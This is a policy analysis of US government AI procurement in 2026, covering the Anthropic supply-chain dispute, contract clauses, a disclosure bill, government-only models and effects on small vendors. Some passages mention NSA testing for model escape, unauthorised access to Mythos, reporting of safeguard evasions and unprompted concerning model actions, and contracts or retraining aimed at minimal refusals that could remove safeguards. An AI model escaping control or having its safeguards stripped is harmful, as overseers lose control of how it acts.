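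Henderson's reading seems better overall, mainly because of the consequences of the majority's. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a certain risk, not just a possible one, as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Nearly all commercial software comes with restrictions. A company that limits the number of users, or forbids customers to copy its code, also controls how its product works. Even OpenAI's safety software could meet the majority's definition if a future defense secretary decided it blocked too much. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA has an obvious interest in that argument, but its concern follows fairly directly from the definition.

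On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while civilian agencies can buy Claude.

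### GSA's proposed AI clause

GSA has also tried to settle usage rights through its standard contract terms. In March 2026, about a week after Trump's order, it proposed a new clause for AI sold through the Multiple Award Schedule, its government-wide catalogue. The clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. It was still a proposal in July, when GSA heard objections at a listening session.

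A clause giving agencies an irrevocable right to use a model for any lawful purpose would extend the Pentagon's rule to civilian agencies. The word "irrevocable" may matter as much as "any lawful", because developers revise their usage policies as they learn what their models can do. If a company discovered a year after signing that its model gave dangerously bad advice on some task, it could warn agencies but could not withdraw their permission to use the model for that task. Resellers would also have a problem, because they can only pass on rights that the developer has given them.

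The clause would also change how suppliers bargain. Hegseth had to confront Anthropic directly, and Anthropic could respond. A standard clause in a catalogue is more like an entry requirement, because a developer that objected would have to give up the easiest route to hundreds of agencies, including those that would never want to use its model for surveillance or weapons. The government would get consistent terms without arguing with each company separately, which helps small agencies with few lawyers.

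### The October Senate bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a different use of the Pentagon's buying power. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon much more about their models and security. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules.

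Companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, the trained parameters that someone could steal and run elsewhere. They would also report past cases in which someone evaded a model's safeguards or a model took concerning actions unprompted. The deadlines depend on the type of information:

| What a company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights | 72 hours after discovery |
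| Report a material weakness or worrying behavior in a model | Seven days after finding that it is material |
| Certify that its earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Which developers the bill covers depends largely on how the final rules measure the value of a deal. The 2025 prototype agreements could bring in all four developers if the threshold refers to the ceiling, but might bring in none if it refers to money committed, which was only about $2 million each at signing.

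The bill addresses a better-founded version of Michael's worry. An agency can't tell from a model's parameters whether someone has tampered with them, so it makes sense to ask every large supplier about theft, sabotage and strange behavior. The answers would give the Pentagon evidence about a particular model, whereas the Anthropic designation relied largely on distrust of the company.

Developers would have to tell the Pentagon about their models, but the reporting duties don't require the Pentagon to tell developers or the public how it uses them. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Better reporting should reduce some of the dangers, but an agency can still use a perfectly secure model to watch millions of people.

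### Bargaining between one buyer and a few developers

A buyer's usual power is to take its money elsewhere. That power was weak here. Anthropic's prototype agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, a tiny part of its revenue. The company estimated, however, that the full set of government measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. Even if that meant only $2 billion, the government could do at least ten times as much damage by excluding Anthropic as by refusing to spend its share of the prototype money:

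$2 billion ÷ $200 million = 10

The estimate comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to make the harm look large. Anthropic's rapid growth since then doesn't disprove it, because Lin suspended most of the measures after a month. The comparison suggests that the government's strongest leverage was its power over Anthropic's other customers. That power came from security law and from contractors' fear of losing Pentagon work, though contracts gave the government a reason to use it.

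Competition among developers also helped the Pentagon. Suppose four developers would all prefer to ban autonomous weapons. If all four insist, the Pentagon must accept the ban or use weaker models. If one gives way, it gets the work, and the other three lose business without preventing the use they objected to. Each company has a reason to give way before the others do. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers signed agreements with the Pentagon. An agreement among the developers to insist on the same restrictions might also break competition law.

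Each extra supplier makes it harder for any developer to insist on limits on how its model is used, which is a drawback of the usual advice to buy from several. People who want firm limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons would do better to seek them from Congress than from developers, because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

Developers still had some bargaining power. OpenAI obtained limits on surveillance and kept its own safety software. The Pentagon still needed Claude for months after calling it a threat. In April, Amodei and White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about Mythos, a new cybersecurity model the government wanted to use. Officials had punished Anthropic over a model they could replace, but they found it harder to ignore the company when it had something they couldn't readily get elsewhere.

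Anthropic could also afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from other customers. A start-up with the Pentagon as its main customer would find it much harder to refuse a contract term allowing "any lawful use", and might go out of business before it could win in court.

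## Models the state can use and the public cannot

Mythos, the cybersecurity model that brought Anthropic and the White House back into talks, was not on general sale. If governments regularly had models like it to themselves, the case about concentration would no longer depend on prices or lock-in, because the state would simply hold AI that nobody else could buy. Government access to a model can differ from public access in four main ways:

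| Kind of access | What differs from the public product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A public model in a secure setting | The servers and the handling of data | ChatGPT Gov |
| A version adapted for government | How the model responds, especially what it refuses | Claude Gov |
| A model released only to selected users | Who may have it | Claude Mythos 5 |
| An unreleased model | Only the developer has it, and sometimes government testers | GPT-5.6 in early June 2026 |

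A product's name is a poor guide to its place in this table. A "military edition" may be an ordinary model on separate servers.

### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

ChatGPT Gov, available to agencies since at least January 2025, is the clearest case. Agencies could run it in their own Microsoft cloud and manage their own security there. It used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model for all users, under the company's usual usage policies, according to OpenAI's *გაიცანით ChatGPT Gov*, the Georgian version of its announcement.

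ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which joined the Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, in August 2026, seem to offer mostly what a large company could also buy. A defence official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that the Pentagon can't put controlled unclassified information on a commercial model, so engineers built ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment with extra security functions. On its first day it ran GPT-5.4, according to Vincent, although GPT-5.6 was already on public sale. Grok for Government offers a choice of reasoning speeds, shared workspaces and reusable "playbooks" for repeated tasks, and the Pentagon suggested using it for market research and supply-chain management.

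Most of the work is setting up and securing the environment around the model. A former official who took part in such tests told Nextgov/FCW that the Defense Information Systems Agency has to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, and compile the data the model will use. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could gain access or the model could escape.

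Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon also said they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI thinks ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. Even on classified networks, OpenAI allows its models to run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices in the field, such as drones.

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov goes further, because Anthropic changed how the model behaves. The company announced the current set in June 2025 and restricted it to national security customers working in classified environments. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top-secret ones, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic lists four improvements over its ordinary models:

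- They refuse less often when they handle classified material.
- They understand intelligence and defence documents better.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They interpret complex cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysts.

Anthropic also said the models went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. It published no measurements with the announcement, so the size of the improvements is unknown.

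The lower refusal rate makes sense for these customers. Caution is reasonable in a public chatbot when someone pastes in a document marked "secret", since the user may have stolen it. An intelligence analyst reads such documents all day, and a model that refuses to handle them is useless for that work. The lower refusal rate gives the state something the public can't have, but very few members of the public could lawfully use it. The other three changes resemble the customization a bank might want so that a model understood banking jargon. Anthropic did not say that Claude Gov reasons better than the publicly available Claude.

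### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon seems to have wanted a much broader change from OpenAI. The Intercept points out that ordinary ChatGPT won't help a user rank targets for a drone strike. The disputed amendment to OpenAI's prototype contract lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The amendment doesn't specify what kinds of request they should stop refusing.

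That omission matters because a refusal rate mixes two very different things. Suppose analysts send a model 1,000 requests, of which the contract permits 950 and forbids 50 (invented figures):

| Model | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 80 | 50 | 13% |
| Version adapted with care | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Version without safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0% |

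The carefully adapted version is a better product than the public one and stays within every limit. But a contract that specifies only the lowest refusal rate favours the version without safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. The wording allows that reading, though it would also fit a buyer who only wanted the chatbot to stop declining routine military work.

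The amendment is probably a draft, as OpenAI says, and a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in no active contract with the company. Both denials concern only that wording, and neither rules out a more permissive model under another description. OpenAI's February contract for classified networks has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but much weaker evidence that it got one.

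### Fable and Mythos

A model that refuses fewer requests can give its users more capability. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reports that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. When a Fable user asks about certain subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A novelist would notice no difference, but someone using Fable to test a power company's network for weaknesses might get only the weaker model's help.

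Anthropic said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the government was never the only user. Anthropic gave the earlier Mythos Preview to a limited group in April, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Quartz (2026). For these companies it was an expensive commercial product, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. The NSA was using Mythos by June. Access was meant only for organisations that Anthropic had selected, but a few people got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it.

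OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Claw Times describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as a more permissive variant of GPT-5.5 for people who defend critical infrastructure. It is the highest of three tiers, above the ordinary model and a version for verified defensive work.

In these cases the developers held a model back because they feared misuse, and the public got a Mythos-class model about two months after the first partners did. On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos that ended public access. It eased the restrictions about a week before GPT-5.6 went on general release in July, according to DW. The government therefore kept a frontier model from the public for roughly three weeks, through trade law rather than procurement.

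### Access before release

Governments can also get access to models before their developers release them to anyone. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing to what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. These agreements are voluntary and cover testing rather than purchases.

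Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, extended the idea to other agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. The government tests a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, using a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
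3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days of access back from a model's release to trusted partners, although press accounts tend to count back from its public release. The government's lead over the public is therefore up to 30 days plus the time between the two releases.

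GPT-5.6 gives an idea of the total. OpenAI had been previewing it with the government for about a month when it released the model to around 20 partners on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, 12 days later:

30 days + 12 days = 42 days

The government had about six weeks' notice of the model, though some of the "previewing" took place in meetings and may not have involved using it.

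*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said within days of the order that it would take part in the government's reviews. It is less clear how voluntary the GPT-5.6 restrictions were. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request and that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government" (Fortune, 2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. Needing officials' approval for each customer goes well beyond telling them who the customers are, and the memo is probably the more candid account. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

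The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. The order includes a statement that it creates no compulsory licensing. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the Commerce Department shut down access to its rival's models, and it could reasonably have expected the same treatment if it refused. The Center, a liberal think tank critical of this administration, nevertheless accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Most of its argument is about secrecy. It gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. There is no sign that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the White House shows the finished framework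 only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The public has also lost some information it might have used to judge these decisions. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

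How much power early access gives the state depends on what officials may do with the model. The order says access will be subject to "use" requirements but doesn't specify them. If officials can only measure the model, they gain useful knowledge and a little time to prepare. If the NSA can also use it to look for flaws in common software, a month of early access matters much more, because the flaws it found would stay useful until the software's makers fixed them, even after everyone else had the model. The order points towards defence. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing such flaws, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret.

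### Purchase, testing or choice

| Arrangement | Who had access before or instead of the public | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | National security agencies | Purchase |
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government | Pentagon staff, using models much like the public ones | Purchase |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Selected companies and at least one agency | Developer's choice, with government involvement in Mythos 5 |
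| CAISI tests | Government testers | Voluntary agreements |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Government officials, then about 20 partners | A government request that would have been hard to refuse |

Government contracts produced the adapted models, which differ least from what the public can buy. The larger differences in access came from developers' caution and the government's authority over national security. Shorter, more competitive contracts would do little to reduce these differences, because the government could still ask for early access to models it hadn't paid for.

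Government purchasing has some influence on which models companies build. Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from government customers, and the Pentagon requested Mission Models in a contract. If a future version of such a model were much more capable than any model on sale to the public, and not just less likely to refuse requests, long-term contracts would be an obvious way to pay for it.

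### How long government staff wait

Most government employees are a long way from the officials who saw GPT-5.6 in June. They use what their agency has approved, and approval takes time:

| Model or service | Starting point | Government availability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public release, May 2024 | ChatGPT Gov, by January 2025 | Up to about 8 months |
| GPT-5.6 | Clearance for public launch, reported 8 July 2026 | Still "soon" on GenAI.mil on 31 August | More than 54 days |
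| GPT-5.4 | On Amazon's government cloud, June 2026 | GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | OpenAI's announcement, 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |

The first two rows measure the delay after public release, or something close to it. GPT-5.6 had already missed the Pentagon's 30-day target by more than three weeks. Officials in Washington learned about the model roughly six weeks before the public could use it, while staff on the military's main AI portal were still waiting for it more than seven weeks after its public launch was cleared.

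The other two rows measure delays inside government. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that federal users could get GPT-5.4 through Amazon in June, so the model was ready for government work well before the portal had it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gave the February date as the start of a new phase of its national security work, but in June a company official still expected to finish in early July. Grok was also late, arriving at the end of August after the U.S. Department of Defense had promised it for "early 2026".

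These are slow cases. According to Anthropic, the usual delay for Claude for Government is two days, so security checks don't have to take months, at least for less sensitive work on a service that is already approved.

Having the newest model wouldn't solve everything. The official who compared 20 minutes with Claude at home to four hours on government systems blamed missing connections and agents more than the models. The tasks may not have been the same, and the experience isn't universal. In July, the Pentagon was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

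The same official told Vincent that the department had a vision for closing the gap but should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

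## Effects on smaller vendors, resellers and open-weight models

Large agreements also affect which companies get to sell AI to the government. Suppose 40 offices each hold a competition for document-search software, and a small company has a one in four chance of winning each. If the offices combine their needs into one contract, the company's average sales stay the same, but its risk of selling nothing changes enormously:

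- 40 separate competitions: 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000
- One combined competition: 0.75, or 3 in 4

A large company that loses a contract can absorb the loss and wait ten years for the next one, but a start-up with a year's cash can't. If officials choose a supplier without competition, as in the August 2026 Palantir memo, the start-up has no chance to win the contract.

Security approval is also harder on small firms because much of the cost is the same however many customers a firm has. If approval costs $1 million (an invented figure), that comes to $1,000 per user for a company with 1,000 government users and $1 per user for a company with a million. Waiting for approval also costs money. A digest of procurement news from George Mason University (2025) quotes the Pentagon's acting chief information officer announcing a faster process to replace one that took "months or years".

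### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage had already overcome these obstacles. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, founded it in 2023 to give agencies secure access to many companies' AI models through one platform. According to CyberScoop, it held FedRAMP High approval, then the top level for cloud services. In August 2025 it had to compete with ChatGPT and Claude, which were each offered to agencies for $1.

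On 15 August the company protested to GAO against GSA's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) sets out its main complaints:

- Purchasing rules require the price of a commercial product to reflect a catalogue or market price, and $1 did not.
- ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without FedRAMP approval, and neither product met the rules for export-controlled or controlled unclassified information.
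- Agencies had no price for the second year or later, which risked lock-in.
- GSA had avoided proper competition.
- GSA had sold the products through the reseller Carahsoft, although its own strategy called for direct deals with manufacturers.

A week later, Ask Sage protested Google's 47-cent offer on much the same grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

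The security complaint is a good reason to doubt how useful the cheap products were at first, but a weaker reason to cancel the deals, because an agency still had to approve a product before putting its data into it. The complaint about later prices was stronger, because agencies that signed up in 2025 couldn't know what they would pay after the offer ended.

GAO dismissed the two protests on 18 December without ruling on any of this. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA replied that it had awarded no new contract, because it had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's existing Schedule contract in June 2024 and the $1 offer only changed the price list. GAO agreed, and it normally treats a change to an existing contract as contract administration, which it doesn't review. It used the same reasoning for Claude, which GSA had added to the contract in July 2025, only a month before the offer.

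An exception applies when a change takes a contract beyond its original scope, since the agency should normally have opened the extra work to competition. Ask Sage raised this argument only after GSA asked for dismissal. GAO replied that only a company that had bid, or might bid, for the contract itself could make the argument. Ask Sage was one of more than 300 companies whose products Carahsoft sold under the contract, so legally it was Carahsoft's supplier, not its competitor. GAO acknowledged that the $1 price might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but said this did not give the company a direct enough interest.

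The decisions follow GAO's earlier cases and seem right as a reading of its powers. But they mean that software companies may have no right to a hearing at GAO when they lose business to a $1 price, even though such a price cut can change a market as much as a new contract can. Ask Sage had reached federal buyers through Carahsoft since September 2024, and could not challenge the deal because of that arrangement. A rival reseller might have had the right to raise the scope argument, but it would have had less at stake. Chaillan complained of "exploitative loopholes", according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). GAO did not rule on whether the prices were legal, so that remains unsettled.

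### A free rival inside the Pentagon

By then Ask Sage had a bigger problem in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's free portal for staff. The portal opened 29 days after BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, announced on 10 November 2025 that it would buy Ask Sage for $250 million in cash.

Ask Sage had more than 100,000 users in 16,000 government teams when its sale to BigBear.ai closed, according to *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*. GenAI.mil passed 1.1 million users within two months. The Navy made the portal mandatory, and the Air Force gave users of its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, three weeks to move before shutting it down. Koppelman and Spendley, in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, describe how the portal threatened Ask Sage's business. Their publisher's investment affiliate was betting against BigBear's shares, so it stood to gain from a negative account.

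Even so, Ask Sage reportedly had some protection. The Army kept its existing AI tools, including a workspace that Ask Sage runs under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. Ask Sage also said it could handle secret and top-secret information, which GenAI.mil could not. Chaillan thought Ask Sage had the better product because GenAI.mil users had to start again whenever they switched models.

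BigBear's later financial results are hard to interpret. According to Scott (2026), its revenue rose by 31% to $43.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it also wrote off $76.7 million of goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the acquired company's identifiable assets. Scott doesn't say which acquisition had lost value. Koppelman and Spendley put the price of Ask Sage at ten times its annual recurring revenue, which implies recurring revenue of about $6 million a quarter. BigBear's quarterly revenue grew by about $10 million, so owning Ask Sage could explain more than half the increase.

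A free portal evidently doesn't put every smaller competitor out of business at once. But Ask Sage had classified approvals, a well-connected founder and an Army contract. One month before the free version arrived, it also sold for $250 million, an opportunity most founders don't get. A start-up without the same approvals, connections and contract would probably have had a much harder year.

### The Army's cancelled competition

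The Army had been planning a Modern Software Development contract that could have helped newcomers. It would have run for up to ten years with several suppliers. Officials first expected it to be worth more than $1 billion, and the planned value later reached $10 billion.

Federal News Network's *Army wants more agile approach to software, including how it buys it* describes an unusually open design for buying software. The Army planned to add and remove suppliers often, so a company that missed the first competition could have joined later. It also considered letting each bidder propose its own type of contract, so a company with a finished product could have offered a fixed price even where the Army expected to pay for software built from scratch. Army offices would have remained free to buy elsewhere. Of the 188 companies that commented, 93% supported the overall scope, but only 53% liked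 choosing the contract type separately for each order.

The Army paused the plan in February 2025 and cancelled it on 27 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to consolidate their purchasing. According to Washington Technology's *Army nixes planned $10B agile software development contract* (2025), the requirement was new and had no incumbent, so companies lost the chance to compete but no existing work.

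Four months later the Army signed its $10 billion agreement with Palantir. Bloomberg Government suggested that the timing reflected a deliberate change of strategy. The cancelled contract had the same ceiling, but it was largely for developing and adapting software. The Palantir agreement isn't a straightforward replacement because it covers one company's existing products.

The Army also put its Data Platform 2.0 contract on indefinite hold, MeriTalk reported in its account of the cancellation. The contract would have gone to several data platform suppliers and was meant to improve on what the Army already had. In December 2025, the Army instead ordered another year of Vantage, its Palantir data platform, through sole-source procedures, according to HigherGov (2025). Palantir kept the work, but the order doesn't prove that officials dropped the competition to favour it.

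The Army now tends to consolidate its contracts by supplier. Danielle Moyer, the contracting official who explained the Palantir deal, said her command had found 109 separate contracts for the same Oracle product, each with its own justification for naming the brand. GovCIO Media's *Army Seeks Faster Software Buying Through Contracting Changes* reports that the command was considering consolidating its contracts with any company that sells the government the same item more than once. Moyer also criticised multi-supplier contracts for slowing software purchases by requiring a competition for each one.

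That slow step may be a small company's only chance to win the order. However, combining the Oracle contracts takes little business from rival software makers, because all 109 had already specified Oracle. It would hurt those rivals later if the combined contract made Oracle the easiest choice for an office that hadn't yet decided.

Moyer also wants the Army to test products first and then ask the makers of those that pass for only a price, with no written proposal. The lowest price would win, and the Army would make the award within 30 days. This could help small firms without a team of proposal writers compete on their products, but it would also suit rivals that can afford to sell at a loss.

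Other multi-supplier plans also stalled. In July 2025 the Pentagon halted a planned competition for $15 billion of data and AI work over ten years, including work on its Advana analytics platform. Washington Technology's *Pentagon halts $15B Advana recompete draft solicitation* (2025) reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor, had won a five-year, $674 million contract for Advana in 2021. According to Ground News' *Army bucks trend, to move forward with $50B MAPS contract*, a presentation at an industry conference listed as many as ten such technology contracts that agencies had cancelled or paused.

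### Marketplaces and platforms as a way in

The contract in that headline, the Marketplace for the Acquisition of Professional Services, went ahead after a pause. The Army plans to choose 30 large businesses, 25 small ones and 15 commercial companies in each of five fields. The contract has a $50 billion ceiling and allows up to 350 awards, 125 of them for small businesses. A large contract with many winners can therefore give small firms more opportunity than a series of single-winner contracts.

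However, each contract guarantees a company only $100, and the company has to win orders to earn more. The vehicle also covers professional services such as engineering and IT support, so it will help a small consulting firm more than the developer of a new model.

To choose the 350 winners, the Army had bidders score themselves on their past work and other qualifications, and planned to check the highest scorers. It barred small businesses from forming teams, which would have let them combine their experience. GAO's *Intelligence Consulting Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2026) found in August that the ban violated the Small Business Act. GAO considered the protester's argument because the company, unlike Ask Sage, could bid for the contract itself, and it partly upheld the protest.

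A commercial platform can give small vendors another way to reach military users. A small company with a tool for finding damaged bridges in satellite images, for example, couldn't afford to connect to every data source that Maven uses. If it builds on Palantir's software, it needs only one connection and can reach people who already use Maven. Security approval may also take less work, because the tool runs in an environment the Pentagon has already approved.

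A small company that sells its tool through Palantir's platform becomes dependent on Palantir, which can see which tools are popular and build its own, or change the terms on which others connect. If the Pentagon replaced the platform, the small company would have to rebuild its tool. Whether the arrangement is good for the small company depends on its contract with Palantir, which the public rarely sees. It probably is good for a firm that has no other way to sell to the Pentagon, at least at first.

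Purchasing channels designed for newcomers can also serve established companies. The Pentagon's commercial solutions openings are partly meant to attract new suppliers, yet Palantir took the largest share in fiscal 2025, though nearly three-quarters of its money came from a single $19.6 million award, according to Bloomberg Government.

### Resellers

Resellers have the most obvious reason to fear direct buying, because it removes their fee. Carahsoft received the orders under the first $1 offers while smaller resellers got none, but Carahsoft's advantage may not last as GSA moves towards direct deals.

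Resellers are also losing contract vehicles of their own. The Department of Homeland Security chose more than a dozen companies for an IT reseller contract, then paused the contract because of protests and a review of Trump's executive orders, according to FedScoop. The department also dropped a services competition after deciding that it duplicated contracts GSA already offered.

Resellers make statistics on small-business contracting harder to interpret. Suppose a small reseller sells an agency $1 million of a large company's software and keeps $50,000. Contract records show $1 million going to a small business, although 95% of it passes to the large company. If the agency then buys direct, recorded spending with small firms falls by $1 million, but their income falls by only $50,000. The official small-business share may therefore fall with little effect on small companies that make software,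 and it can be high even when they are doing badly.

### What the spending data show

The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) reported that small firms received nearly 28% of prime contract dollars in fiscal 2025, above the legal goal of 23%. Other counts give a much lower share. The SBA excludes some contracts from its calculation, such as foreign military sales, according to Deltek's *Small Business Federal Contracting*. An official GSA report includes all contracts. Bloomberg Government classifies companies by their federal contract revenue instead of using the legal definition of a small business.

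| Source | Money to small firms | Total counted | Share | Who counts as small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | $179 billion | About $640 billion (implied) | 28% | Legally small businesses |
| GSA | $173 billion | $812 billion | 21% | Legally small businesses |
| Bloomberg Government | $124 billion | $810 billion | 15% | Companies with under $50 million a year in prime contracts |

The GSA figure may still be too high. Deltek, a company that sells contracting data, found that the State Department had wrongly recorded $21.6 billion of small-business awards in September 2025 and did not reverse them until the next fiscal year. If GSA's total includes the error, the correct share is about 19%.

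The trend is also in dispute. *Trump's Contracting Catastrophe is Turning Main Street into Pain Street* (2026), by Democrats on the Senate Small Business Committee, reported a 19% fall in small-business dollars between an earlier 16-month period and the first 16 months of Trump's term. But the earlier period includes two Septembers and the later one only one. September ends the fiscal year, when agencies rush to commit money before it expires. If September spending were double that of a normal month, the missing September alone would produce a fall of nearly 6%. September spending would have to be about six times normal to explain the whole 19%.

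Comparing full fiscal years avoids the problem. The same Democrats report more than $176 billion for fiscal 2024. GSA's figure for 2025 is 2% lower, and it could be 14% lower without the State Department's error. A real decline therefore seems likely, but its size depends mostly on that error.

Evidence about newcomers is thinner. The number of federal contractors fell by 3% in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The data company GovSpend counted 9,112 first-time winners partway through that year, compared with 11,908 in all of fiscal 2024, but the 24% drop could shrink or disappear once the full year is counted. Federal obligations to national security companies backed by venture capital or private equity, however, rose by 22% to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). That figure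 accompanies a ranking of 100 such companies, which favours the successful ones.

All these numbers cover many kinds of purchases, from construction to drones. For AI, Denford and colleagues found that agencies had reserved about 34% of 1,743 contracts for small businesses. That percentage is by number of contracts, not by value, so a $50,000 study counts as much as a billion-dollar platform. Agencies reserved only one contract for women-owned small businesses and 12 for firms owned by disabled veterans.

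*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the leading vendors by value. None of them develops frontier models. Most of the money in contracts labelled "AI" goes to companies that build systems around models or advise agencies on them, so a concentration index based on these contracts would be a poor measure of who controls the models.

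### Open-weight models

Small vendors can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight model and build on it, subject to its licence. An agency may pay nothing for the model itself, and no supplier can raise the model's price or withdraw it. The agency still has to pay for servers and engineers, and get security approval for the system the model runs in.

Some government users can already choose open models. Ask Sage offers both open-source and commercial models, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Ask Sage on its sale. The Pentagon uses Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Palantir, and may later get open models from Reflection.

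The government's most accessible AI services offer less choice. All three models on GenAI.mil are proprietary, and the five discounted AI products on GSA's November price list are commercial services. An employee who wants to try an open-weight model would generally need help from the agency's technical staff or from a company like Ask Sage.

Discounts also make open-weight models less attractive. Suppose it costs an agency $700,000 a year to run one, whether staff use it a little or a lot (an invented figure). A commercial model of the same quality would cost $1 million at list price, so the open one saves $300,000. With OpenAI's 50% discount, the commercial model costs $500,000 and becomes the cheaper choice. The agency would now need far more use before the open model paid off:

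$700,000 ÷ 0.50 = $1.4 million of use at list price

At $1 a year, no amount of use would have been enough. The discounts therefore help OpenAI compete with free models as well as with Anthropic and Google. A platform that serves many agencies could spread the $700,000 among them, which is one of the better arguments for using companies like Ask Sage.

Open-weight models also make it harder for developers to limit how the government uses AI. A developer has almost no way to stop an agency from using a downloaded model for surveillance or weapons. It can write limits into the licence, but it can't see how the agency uses the model, and the agency can retrain the model to refuse less often. A contractor with a downloaded model also depends less on its developer, but the government can still ban the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

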